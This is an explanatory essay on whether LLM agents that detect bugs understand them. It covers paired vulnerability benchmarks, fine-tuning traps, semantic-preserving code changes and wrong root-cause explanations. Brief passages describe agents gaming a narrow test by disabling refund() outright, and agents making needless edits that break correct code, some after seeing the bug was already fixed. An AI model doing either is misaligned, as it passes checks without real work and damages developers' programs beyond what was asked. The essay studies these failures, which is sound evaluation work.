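# Does an LLM agent that finds a bug understand it? Telling detection from comprehension in evaluations

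## What is the difference between detecting a bug and understanding it?

A bug is a mistake in a computer program. Developers look for bugs by reading and running code, and they now give part of this work to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on enormous amounts of text that can read code, write it and answer questions about it. The simplest question to ask a model is whether a piece of code has a bug. The model's yes-or-no answer is its verdict, which anyone who already knows about the bug can quickly check. Detection means only a correct verdict or a correct report that a bug exists.

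Comprehension is harder to grade than detection. Comprehending a bug means knowing how it works well enough to explain it, predict its effects and say what would remove it. People often detect a problem without comprehending it. For example, a driver who hears a grinding noise from a wheel knows that something is wrong with the car but may be mistaken about what it is.

A language model on its own only turns text into text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists what deployed products add: wrappers, tools, retrieval, external memory and closed-loop action, in which the result of one step feeds into the next. The software around the model is its harness, and a model in a harness is an agent. An agent that hunts for bugs can open files, run the program, read the error message and try something else, which affects how strong its verdict is as evidence. If the program crashes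 on the agent's third attempt, the program has a bug, even if the agent is wrong about the cause.

### From defect to failure

Programmers sometimes use "bug" to mean a mistake in the code and sometimes to mean the wrong behaviour it causes. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003), Andreas Zeller separated the two and described the chain of events between them. A programmer makes a mistake in the code, called a defect. Some input makes the computer execute the defective lines, which puts a wrong value into the program's memory. Zeller calls this an infection. The infection spreads until it produces a failure, which is wrong behaviour that someone outside the program can observe.

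The chain can break at any step. Defective code that never runs does no harm, and a later step may overwrite a wrong value before anyone notices it. A program without failures can therefore still have defects. The root cause of a failure is the defect together with the chain of events that leads from it to the failure, so a person who names the faulty line has identified only part of the root cause.

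A program's state is the information it holds at one moment that can affect what it does next. Zeller counted 42,991 variables in a single state of the GNU C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and one run passes through millions or billions of such states. A much smaller description is often enough, such as a state machine, which describes a program as a set of states and the transitions that actions cause between them. For example, a turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked; a coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. An invariant is a statement that should hold in every state the program can reach.

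Whether a program's behaviour is wrong depends on its specification, meaning what the program is supposed to do, whether written down or implied. Without a formal specification, Zeller wrote, "there are no errors, only surprises", and someone has to decide whether the surprising behaviour is acceptable. Complete specifications are rare. A developer writing on Mozilla's blog said that the intended behaviour of most programs exists partly in the programmer's mind, partly in the user's, partly in the documentation, "and partly nowhere".

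### An order with two refunds

The following invented program is small enough to describe completely. An online shop keeps a record of each order. One field, `state`, holds one of four labels: NEW, PAID, SHIPPED or REFUNDED. Another field, `paid_at`, is empty at first and later holds the time of payment. Three actions change the record.

```
pay():     if state is not NEW: refuse
           take the money; paid_at = now; state = PAID

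ship():    if paid_at is empty: refuse
           send the parcel; state = SHIPPED

refund():  if paid_at is empty: refuse
           send the money back; state = REFUNDED
```

Under the shop's rules, a customer pays once, for a new order. The shop ships only PAID orders, refunds only PAID or SHIPPED orders, and does nothing more once an order is REFUNDED. Four states and three actions make twelve cases, and the program breaks the rules in three of them (in bold).

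| State | pay() | ship() | refund() |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEW | intended: go to PAID; actual: the same | intended: refuse; actual: the same | intended: refuse; actual: the same |
| PAID | intended: refuse; actual: the same | intended: go to SHIPPED; actual: the same | intended: go to REFUNDED; actual: the same |
| SHIPPED | intended: refuse; actual: the same | **intended: refuse; actual: send a second parcel, stay in SHIPPED** | intended: go to REFUNDED; actual: the same |
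| REFUNDED | intended: refuse; actual: the same | **intended: refuse; actual: send a parcel, go to SHIPPED** | **intended: refuse; actual: send the money again, stay in REFUNDED** |

The program never clears `paid_at` once the customer has paid, so the field distinguishes NEW from the other three states but not those three from one another. `ship()` and `refund()` therefore succeed in PAID, SHIPPED and REFUNDED. Ordinary purchases never reach a bold cell, so a tester who pays, ships and refunds in the usual order will find nothing wrong.

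The shop must never refund more money than the customer paid. The calls pay, refund, refund break this invariant. Someone who watched only the label would miss this, because the order is in REFUNDED both before and after the last call. The label also stays the same when the shop sends the second parcel for an order in SHIPPED. Whether that is a bug depends on the specification, since a shop that wanted an easy way to replace lost parcels might intend it.

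### Three agents with the same report

Suppose that three agents examine this program and all report that customers can get a refund twice. Asked why, they give different answers.

Agent A attributes the bug to two simultaneous requests that both pass the check before either has changed the state. Agent B attributes it to a missing check for an earlier refund in `refund()` and concludes that the rest of the program is correct. Agent C points out that `ship()` and `refund()` both test a timestamp when they should test the state.

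Two requests for the same order would produce two refunds here, whether they arrived simultaneously or a week apart. A's explanation describes a common type of bug, but it covers only the simultaneous case. A developer who trusted A would make requests for the same order wait in a queue, and the second request would still produce a refund.

B comes much closer. Suppose a developer follows B and makes `refund()` accept only orders in PAID or SHIPPED, as the rules require. Two refunds in a row no longer work, but the warehouse can still call `ship()` on the refunded order. `ship()` checks the timestamp, sends the parcel and sets the state to SHIPPED, which allows another refund. The sequence pay, refund, ship, refund therefore refunds the customer twice, even though `refund()` itself is now correct. (A permanent "already refunded" mark would prevent the second refund, but the warehouse would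 still send parcels to customers who had been refunded.) Only C's account covers all three bold cells, and the change it suggests, testing `state` in both functions, fixes all three.

On detection, A, B and C get the same score.

### What would count as understanding

According to *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022), virtually all philosophers accept that a person can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by memorizing it. Such a person can't reason with the explanation. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reasoning matters: constructing explanations, evaluating them, or using them to work out how the outcome would change if the circumstances did. The last has the most supporters.

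Its best-known version comes from the philosopher James Woodward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation of why a quantity E has the value e needs a true generalisation E = f(C), which gives the value of E for each value of the cause C, and the actual condition, C = c. Together they must yield e, and the generalisation must also show how E would have differed for other values of C. Woodward calls the questions that such an explanation can answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The changes are interventions, in which somebody alters C without affecting E in any other way, as in a controlled experiment. A generalisation that still holds under such interventions shows what the outcome "depends upon", in the words of Hitchcock and Woodward.

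A standard example in this literature is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why, because he would not become pregnant without them either. Agent A's account fails in the same way, because the second refund still goes through when the two requests are a week apart instead of a millisecond.

B makes a different type of mistake. Woodward's followers call a generalisation invariant over the range of interventions under which it still holds. Hooke's law, F = −kX, correctly gives the pull of a spring at many lengths and fails when the spring is stretched too far. B's claim that a check in `refund()` would prevent a second refund holds for orders whose status doesn't change after the first refund, but fails for orders that `ship()` moves back to SHIPPED. C can handle these orders and stranger cases too. For example, C can work out that if `refund()`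 cleared `paid_at`, both wrong cells in the REFUNDED row would disappear, but the second parcel from SHIPPED would remain.

Questions about cause are hard to settle in history or medicine because nobody can rerun the past, but anyone can rerun a program. Zeller relies on this when he defines the cause of a failure as the smallest difference between the actual situation and the closest possible one in which the failure does not occur. By this definition, nobody can be sure of a cause until they have changed it and seen the failure go away.

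*Scientific Debugging*, a textbook chapter by Zeller, works through a sorting program that prints "0 11" when it should print "11 14". Zeller first guesses that the list is correct until it reaches the sorting routine. If so, the routine should receive two items, but it receives three, so he rejects the guess. He then changes the number of items by hand from 3 to 2, and the output is correct. Finally, he corrects the line that passes the wrong number, which removes the failure. Zeller calls the result a diagnosis, meaning a theory that explains the earlier observations and predicts later ones. A's account of the double refund explains the original observation, but its next prediction is wrong.

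In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers need a theory of their program, which covers much more than one failure. He considered this theory the main product of programming, and the program's text and documentation secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone who has a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it.

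Naur's evidence was experience with large programs. One team wrote a compiler, and a second team set out to extend it with the full documentation and the first team's advice. In several major cases the second team proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the design, though the documentation discussed them at length. The first team saw the problem at once and had simple solutions. About ten years later, after other programmers had modified the compiler without the first team's guidance, its original structure was still visible but no longer effective. Naur also described an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years. They relied almost exclusively on their existing knowledge of the system and on its annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help.

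According to Naur, a person who has the theory of a program can say what in the world each part of the text corresponds to, justify why each part is as it is, and respond to a demand for change in a way that fits the design. The order program shows why the first ability matters. `paid_at` corresponds to a past event, which remains a fact whatever happens afterwards, while `state` corresponds to where the order stands now. Whether a parcel may leave the shop depends on `state`, but the code checks `paid_at`. B's patch to `refund()` improves the program's behaviour, but B wrote it without understanding this.

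Naur also believed that nobody can write such a theory down completely, because it depends on seeing similarities that can't be expressed as rules. If he was right, no finite set of answers would prove that a programmer has the theory, but an examiner can still test for each of the three abilities.

Philosophers also disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver and others who study mechanisms want as much relevant detail as possible. Michael Strevens leaves out everything that makes no difference to the outcome, so an explanation of why a window broke can omit where the splinters went. C does not mention how the bank moves the money. On Strevens's view, this omission does not make C any worse. That seems right for debugging, because a coarse account can still be enough to answer every what-if question about the defect correctly.

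### Tests made for people

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet a good mark usually means that the student knows the subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked why this works for people and whether it works for language models. They argue that it works for people because they misunderstand things in few and regular ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

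An interpretation of a concept is a function that labels each relevant text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let g be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that only g, among the interpretations in H, labels every text in S correctly. A person who labels all of S correctly therefore understands the concept. This doesn't follow for a model that can have an interpretation outside H, because that interpretation can match g on all of S and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

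"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce one, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rate was 0.55 for judging whether an example fitted the concept, 0.40 for producing examples and 0.40 for editing them. The models also judged examples they had produced themselves. On a scale where 0 means the judgments agreed perfectly with what the model had set out to produce and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

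In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that Mancoridis and colleagues made the failure rates look worse than they are by doubling them. The critic halves all three, to 28%, 20% and 20%. This is right for judging examples, where guessing gets half the answers right and doubling sets the rate for guessing at 1. It seems wrong for the other two tasks, since Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only for tasks where guessing is right half the time. Two other objections are stronger. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, and students do memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so H is larger than the argument supposes. The models are also old by now, so the rates are no guide to current ones. Whatever the rates, a test that works for people works for a model only if the model doesn't go wrong in ways that people don't.

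A human reviewer who writes that customers can get a refund twice has usually followed an order through the code to find that out. A language model could write the same sentence without doing so, because it has read many bug reports in which "refund" and "twice" probably often appear close together. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came near human performance on a test about arguments in ordinary language by using accidental correlations in the test data, which people taking the test usually don't notice. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

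### An inner model or a bundle of abilities

All this assumes that understanding is something separate from right answers, which not everyone accepts. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) discusses a functional definition, on which performance on specific tasks is enough to infer understanding. On that definition, AI researchers seem to have repeatedly raised the standard after machines met it. Chess, for example, was a benchmark for machine intelligence until programs mastered it, and then researchers replaced it with something harder. Some philosophers also treat understanding as a cluster of abilities. On such a view, an agent that could explain, predict, trigger and remove the double refund would understand it, and no further evidence of understanding would be needed.

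Other accounts require a particular internal basis for understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, which must come from that model rather than from luck or memorised cases. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) equates understanding a domain with having a mental model of its structure that makes prediction possible. Sceptics ask for more, citing the symbol-grounding problem, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and only ever gets from symbols to other symbols. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of understanding, and that the same machine may understand by some accounts and not by others.

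An evaluator doesn't have to settle whether understanding is an inner model or a bundle of abilities, because both views lead to the same tests. If it is an inner model, the outward evidence is consistently correct answers to many different questions, including ones nobody could have prepared for. If it is a bundle of abilities, the evaluator has to test each ability. Either way, the bug finder has to explain bugs, predict how code will behave, and make repairs, all on unfamiliar code.

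The views differ on how far success at one task is evidence of success at another. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, observe that a person who can explain a thing can usually also diagnose it and predict what it will do, so we test one ability and presume the others. They consider this risky with language models, whose outputs emerge from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. Freeborn's "fractured understanding" similarly describes competence spread over fragments that each work locally. If they are right, an evaluation has to measure each ability separately, because a good explanation from agent C doesn't guarantee a good repair.

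Queloz and Beckmann also object to behavioural tests in general. They argue that a model can score highly by using shortcuts, and that a user facing a new case wants to know whether to trust the process that produced the answer, which requires looking inside the model. The objection has force, because tests on altered and unfamiliar code make shortcuts harder to use but cannot rule them out.

For now, we can use "mental model" to mean the picture of a program that an AI's answers imply, without claiming anything about its inner experience. B's answers imply a shop in which `ship()` refuses refunded orders.

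### Seven things to ask of a bug finder

Evaluations test seven abilities, which can be roughly ranked from lower to higher. The ranking is rough because an agent can show a higher ability while lacking a lower one, as A does when it produces a double refund that it cannot explain. An agent can also succeed at any of the seven without understanding the bug.

- *Flag* the code as faulty. A model that calls every program faulty will be right about the order program. Paired tests show a model the faulty code and its repaired version and require the right verdict on each, which makes this trick useless.

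- *Locate* the defect. Zeller's delta debugging can do much of this mechanically. It takes one run that works and one that fails, and narrows the difference between them step by step, testing each time whether the failure persists. At the end the algorithm has isolated a piece of input, a code change or a part of the state that brings the failure about. There is no theory of the program anywhere in it.

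- *Explain* the mechanism. Here rote learning is enough, as Khalifa and colleagues point out for people. An agent may have met a well-written account of a stale timestamp check during training and reproduce it because the code looks similar.

- *Predict* what the program will do next. Someone who has read the shop's rules and never seen the code can fill in the whole table from the rules alone and get nine cells out of twelve right. The three cells where the program breaks the rules are therefore the ones worth asking about, and the same caution applies when an evaluator asks a model to write down the state machine of a real system.

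- *Trigger* the failure. The order program allows 27 different sequences of three calls. A script that tries them all is bound to hit on pay, refund, refund. A will succeed too, with its simultaneous requests, and the success will look like confirmation of a wrong theory.

- *Repair* the defect. Zeller's lecture slides, *Fixing the Defect*, require a developer to know beforehand how a change will break the chain from defect to failure, and list changing code "until something works" among the bad habits. An agent with one failing test can do precisely that. If the test only forbids a second refund, it will pass once the agent has disabled `refund()` altogether.

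- *Find related defects*, in this case get from `refund()` to `ship()`. For Naur the recognition of similar cases was the core of having a theory, and the part that no rule could replace. In a program this small, a text search for `paid_at` replaces it quite well. The search leads straight to `ship()`. In a larger shop it would lead just as straight to the line that prints the date of payment on the receipt, where a timestamp is exactly what the program needs.

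## Does the verdict follow the bug or the look of the code?

Evaluators usually give a bug finder a set of functions (named pieces of a program, such as `refund()`), some faulty and some sound, and score its verdicts across the whole set. Most of these tests use vulnerabilities, bugs that an attacker could exploit, because public databases list many of them with the code changes that fixed them.

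### What a detection score measures

Recall is the share of the faulty functions that the model flags. Precision is the share of the flagged functions that are faulty. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

A detector that calls every function faulty gets a surprisingly high F1. If half the functions are faulty and half are repaired, its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%, so its F1 is 66.7%. *AEGIS* (2026) makes this point about a test set with 435 functions of each kind. But the detector's false-positive rate on that set is 100%.

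In a paired test, the same detector gets no pairs right, because it is wrong about every repaired version. A coin gets 25%.

Suppose a detector flags every function with probability p, regardless of its content. It flags both versions with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². It gets the pair right with probability p(1 − p), and backwards with the same probability. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, therefore subtract the share of backwards pairs from the share of correct ones. This net score is zero for every such detector, including a coin flip. But the detector's F1 is 2p/(1 + 2p), which it can raise by flagging more functions.

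### Two ways to change the code

If a verdict follows the bug, it should change when we remove the bug and stay the same when we change only how the code looks. In the order program, we can remove the bug by making `ship()` and `refund()` test `state`. To change only the look, we could rename `paid_at` to `t1`, add a comment and swap the order of the functions, and customers could still get two refunds.

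If a model flags both the faulty and the repaired version of a program, it is responding to something the repair didn't change. If renaming the variables changes its verdict, the verdict depended on something that doesn't affect what the program does.

Passing these tests proves less than failing them, since a detector that flags everything passes the second test perfectly. In the paired test, the repair itself can be a clue, because programmers often fix a vulnerability by adding a check. The repaired function is the longer one in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, so anyone who could compare the two versions would find the faulty one that often by picking the shorter one.

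A model can also pass with a wrong explanation. Agent A attributed the double refund to simultaneous requests. The repair doesn't make requests wait for each other, so A would flag the repaired program too and fail the paired test. Agent B attributed it to a missing check in `refund()`. The repaired program has that check, so B would clear it and pass without having identified the defect in `ship()`. To catch B, an evaluator would need a third version in which only `refund()` is repaired, which B would wrongly clear.

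### Paired tests from GPT-4 to Opus 4.8

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the paired score along with PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. PrimeVul has 5,480 pairs, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% on an older dataset. After training on PrimeVul, it had an F1 of 18% on that dataset and got 2.3% of the pairs right. GPT-4 did best of the models, getting 12.94% of pairs right when prompted to reason step by step, but random guessing got 22.7% right in the same experiment. GPT-4 flagged both versions as vulnerable in 54% of pairs.

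This result seems to be the source of a figure that is still repeated. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites PrimeVul for the claim that state-of-the-art models achieve "less than 12% accuracy" in telling vulnerable code from patched code. The best score in PrimeVul was 12.94%, by GPT-4 as it was in early 2024.

Cichoń and Dmitruk published results for newer models in September 2026. They gave 68 models the same 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, asked about each function three times and took the majority verdict. The table lists five of these models under the two trivial detectors, with figures in percent.

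| Detector | Pair right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Backwards | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Coin | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 59.0 |

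GPT-5.2 has the best F1 in the table and comes closest to flagging everything. Cichoń and Dmitruk also ran seven of the models on five other sets of pairs. Across all 42 combinations of model and set, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86), but barely with the share of pairs it got right (0.16).

The coin gets more pairs right than 65 of the 68 models, but it also gets as many pairs backwards as right, so this doesn't show that the models are worse than guessing. Opus 4.8 got 17.7% right and 1.9% backwards, so when its two verdicts differed, they were the right way round nine times out of ten. The same calculation for GPT-4 in 2024 gives about six times out of ten, though on a different set of pairs. But the two verdicts seldom differ. Opus 4.8 gave both versions the same verdict in 80% of pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so in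 87%.

Many of the other models, most of them small, did worse. For 37 of the 68, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the 68, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have if they had judged each one independently. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend on the text that the two versions share.

They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the values that the open models compute internally as they read code. On pairs whose two versions had nearly the same length, the typical probe ranked the faulty version above the repaired one 78% of the time. The verdicts of the six models they examined most closely did so for only 50% to 57% of all pairs. The models' internal values therefore contain information about the difference that their verdicts don't reflect. However, on pairs where the repair had removed code, the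 typical probe fell to 55%, close to chance. It had probably learned what added checks look like rather than what they prevent.

### When one function is not enough

Flaws in the test cause some of these failures. Zhu and colleagues cite Risse and colleagues, who inspected widely used benchmarks and reported that nobody can reliably classify most of the functions in them without knowing how the rest of the program calls those functions.

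I said above that Agent A would be wrong to flag the repaired order program, but that is true only if the shop's server handles requests for the same order one at a time. If it doesn't, two simultaneous refund requests can both pass the new check, and A is right to flag the program. The three functions don't show how the server handles these requests.

Wrong labels add to the problem. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a study by Croft and colleagues that found that 20% to 71% of the labels in vulnerability datasets were inaccurate. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not test people on their pairs, so we don't know what score a very good reviewer would get. They recommend building future tests from pairs that a reader can judge from the function alone.

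I doubt that missing context and wrong labels fully explain the low scores. One of the six sets has 33 pairs that researchers selected or wrote by hand, which should reduce both problems. The seven models got between 6% and 24% of those pairs right, no better than on the other sets, although 33 pairs is a very small sample.

Zhu and colleagues think that models mainly lack the specification. In their example, a program opens an encrypted connection and receives the server's certificate, but never checks that the certificate belongs to the server it meant to reach. The code runs without trouble, and only someone who knows that the check is required can see that an attacker with any valid certificate could impersonate the server. Programmers rarely write such expectations next to the code, so they seldom appear in the code that models are trained on.

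Their system, VulInstruct, extracts these expectations from past repairs and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Zhu and colleagues required a valid explanation as well as a correct verdict, with GPT-5 as the judge, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table. With VulInstruct, the share of PrimeVul pairs that the model got right rose from 18.9% to 22.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 15.9% to 17.6% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 3.2% to 6.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. For DeepSeek-V3, the share with VulInstruct was 17.2%, but it fell to 11.9% when the researchers replaced some of the extracted expectations with raw descriptions of the vulnerabilities they came from, so the expectations helped more than the descriptions.

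The diagnosis is probably right as far as it goes, but even the best of these configurations failed on more than three quarters of the pairs. One much higher result also fits it. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk, a team of agents built by Wang and Huang got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right after first writing down how the code ought to behave. No single model that sees only the function comes near that. (They also note that the strongest models lead small ones by 10 to 15 points when graders check the explanation too, as Lu and colleagues did.)

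### What fine-tuning teaches

Developers often fine-tune a model for bug finding by training it further on labelled examples. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether this teaches a model the root causes of vulnerabilities or only the kind of code in which they tend to occur. They built two datasets with the same faulty functions, using the repaired versions of those functions as the sound examples in one and unrelated functions in the other. They then fine-tuned five open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset.

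The models trained on unrelated functions had an F1 between 78% and 84% on new examples of the same type. Huang and colleagues then tested them on a mix of faulty and repaired functions. The models flagged 97% to 98% of the faulty functions and 94% to 95% of the repaired ones. Their F1 was still about 73%, but a detector that flagged every function would have scored about the same, because the test set has more faulty functions than repaired ones.

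Huang and colleagues call this the semantic trap. A model with this problem would learn from our order program that refund functions are suspicious, and would keep flagging them after the bug was fixed.

Training on the repaired versions helped only a little. Models trained this way gave the right verdict on 56% to 58% of new functions from the same dataset. Huang and colleagues also tried adding explanations to the training data, which GPT-5.4 wrote after being given the correct answer. This mostly made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to flag any function. The share of repaired functions it flagged fell from 94% to 65%, which they present as a large improvement, but the share of faulty functions it flagged also fell, from 97% to 69%. The gap between the two rates grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

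The models are small, and Huang and colleagues claim only that more than half of the labels in their source datasets are correct. Larger models trained on cleaner data might learn more.

### Changing only the look

Huang and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They renamed functions and parameters, inserted comments and blank lines, and added code that never runs. F1 fell by 4 to 7 points for the models trained without explanations and hardly changed for those trained with them.

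Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in a much larger experiment, reported in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (earlier titled *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*). They asked models to name the faulty line, which is harder than giving a verdict. They put a simple mistake into each of 1,307 Python and Java programs, such as a loop that runs one step too far or a plus sign in place of a minus, and gave each model the program and a description of the program's intended behaviour. When a model found the right line, they altered the program without changing its behaviour and asked again.

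Ten models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 750,013 of these tasks. After the alterations, they missed the fault in 78% of the cases where they had found it before. Adding code that never runs reduced detection more than misleading comments, which reduced it more than misleading variable names. The fault's position also mattered, with 56% of the faults that models found in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last.

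One of the programs places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Sonnet 4.5 found the faulty loop, which stopped one row too early. Haroon and colleagues then renamed the main function `howManyQueens` and the board `final_result`, and added a comment saying the function counts queens. After these changes, Sonnet 4.5 blamed a line in a different function.

The 78% figure probably overstates the effect. Haroon and colleagues compare a success on the original program with a second attempt on an altered one, but don't report how often a second attempt on the same program would fail. The models found most faults in the original programs less than half the time, so some of their successes were presumably luck. If a model had a 30% chance of finding any given fault on each attempt, and it retried only the faults it had found, it would miss about 70% of them even if the programs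 were unchanged.

But luck can't explain why the models missed more faults as the number of alterations grew. In Python, they still found 43% of the faults after one alteration and 29% after eight. In Java, the share fell from 16% to 9%. The results for misleading comments are harder to interpret, because a comment that misdescribes the code doesn't change its behaviour but might fool a human reviewer too.

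### Code with nothing to fix

In every paired test, half of the code has had the bug removed. A false alarm on that half loses a point, but an agent allowed to edit the program may act on a false alarm and break something.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, repeatedly repair programs. The programs were C++ solutions, some correct and some not, to 20 competitive programming problems. At each step the model looked for bugs and could either edit the code or answer that there was nothing to fix. The result became the input for the next step, and the model had no memory of earlier steps.

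The damage rate is the share of steps starting from a correct program that end with an incorrect one, and the repair rate is the share of steps starting from an incorrect program that end with a correct one. The widely quoted damage rate of 0.424 and repair rate of 0.041 come from Qwen2.5-7B when it started from correct programs, made one small edit at a time and always chose the most probable next word. When the same model rewrote the whole file at each step, the rates were 0.099 and 0.016. The repair rate was higher than the damage rate in one of the sixteen combinations of model and settings, in which Gemini rewrote whole files that were wrong at the start (0.101 versus 0.073).

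Some of this imbalance is unsurprising, since there are many more ways to break a program than to fix it. The models also had an unusual handicap, because the prompt contained the code but not the problem it was supposed to solve, so they had to guess what the author intended. Still, they could have left the code alone, and often they didn't. In one run, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a calculation and put it back in the next step, giving a reason each time, and it would have kept alternating indefinitely if allowed to continue.

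Wang-Lin and colleagues then looked for a signal inside Qwen2.5-7B that controls this behaviour. They averaged the model's internal activity over programs it confidently called buggy, then subtracted the average over programs it confidently called correct. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it report more problems. When they added enough, the model reported a bug in a correct program that only prints "Hello, World!". Subtracting the difference made the model stop editing, which kept it from breaking any correct program but also from fixing any incorrect one. The signal follows the model's belief, whether or not there is a bug, partly because the researchers sorted the programs by what the model believed and not by whether they worked.

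Larger models do better with more information, but they also edit code unnecessarily. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports from Python projects where the bug had already been fixed. This benchmark, FixedBench, reflects a common situation, since reports often stay open after a bug is fixed. The agents could run the code and, in the standard setup, see from the project's history that the last change had fixed the bug. The right response was to leave the program unchanged, though the agents could edit tests and documentation. The five models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

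A needless change doesn't always mean the agent reached a wrong verdict. Gloaguen and colleagues found in the agents' logs that some had never tried to reproduce the bug, while others had realised it was gone and edited the code anyway.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 61%. Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first didn't help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse (48%). When the prompt also said that the agent could stop if there was nothing to fix, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The agents still fixed as many real bugs as before, so the improvement didn't come from a general reluctance to act.

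It did not extend to incomplete fixes. For 150 reports, Gloaguen and colleagues applied an incorrect fix from a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Given only the report, Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code alone in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With permission to stop, they left it alone in 81% and 94%. These bugs were harder than average, but the agents fixed about a quarter of them in the original code and fewer than one in ten with the incorrect fix in place. An agent that made the same mistake with our shop would read the complaint about double refunds, see that `refund()` now checks the state, and close the report even though `ship()` still let customers get refunded twice.

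## How often does a correct verdict come with a wrong explanation?

A function in an open-source C program converts the address of a network connection into text. For one type of connection, it calls `strncpy`, which copies a limited number of characters, and the call reads memory outside the intended area. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged the function as vulnerable but attributed the problem to a call to `sprintf`, a function known for writing text without checking that it fits. It described the faulty `strncpy` call as "good practice". A developer who trusted this report would probably replace `sprintf` and leave the bug in place.

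A test that checks only the verdict can't catch a wrong explanation when the verdict is right. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example to introduce the largest attempt so far to count these cases.

### Ten models and 114 vulnerabilities

Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 vulnerabilities from real projects, each paired with its repaired version, for a total of 228 samples. Each sample came with the surrounding functions and data types. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each sample, they had to give a verdict and state the root cause under two prompts. The basic prompt contained only code, while the guided prompt also named a type of vulnerability to check for. This produced 4,560 answers.

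GPT-5, the judge model, compared each stated cause with a reference and answered "match" or "mismatch". An explanation could match even if it used different words or approached the bug from a different direction. It failed if it named another cause, pointed to the wrong variable or check, left out an essential causal link, or was generic. The judge ignored intermediate steps, so an explanation could contain errors in those steps and still match.

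The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, and 725 of them (30.3%) came with a mismatched cause. The share was 34.6% under the basic prompt and 26.1% under the guided one. Stronger models also gave wrong explanations. Under the basic prompt, Grok 4 wrongly explained 39 of its 128 correct verdicts.

Lu and colleagues also calculated a reasoning F1, which counts a flagged vulnerability as found only if the model gives the correct cause. The best models had an ordinary F1 of about 60% to 65% and a reasoning F1 of about 29% to 50%. Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the faulty functions but gave the correct cause for fewer than 10% of all the faulty functions, so at least seven in eight of its correct warnings named the wrong cause.

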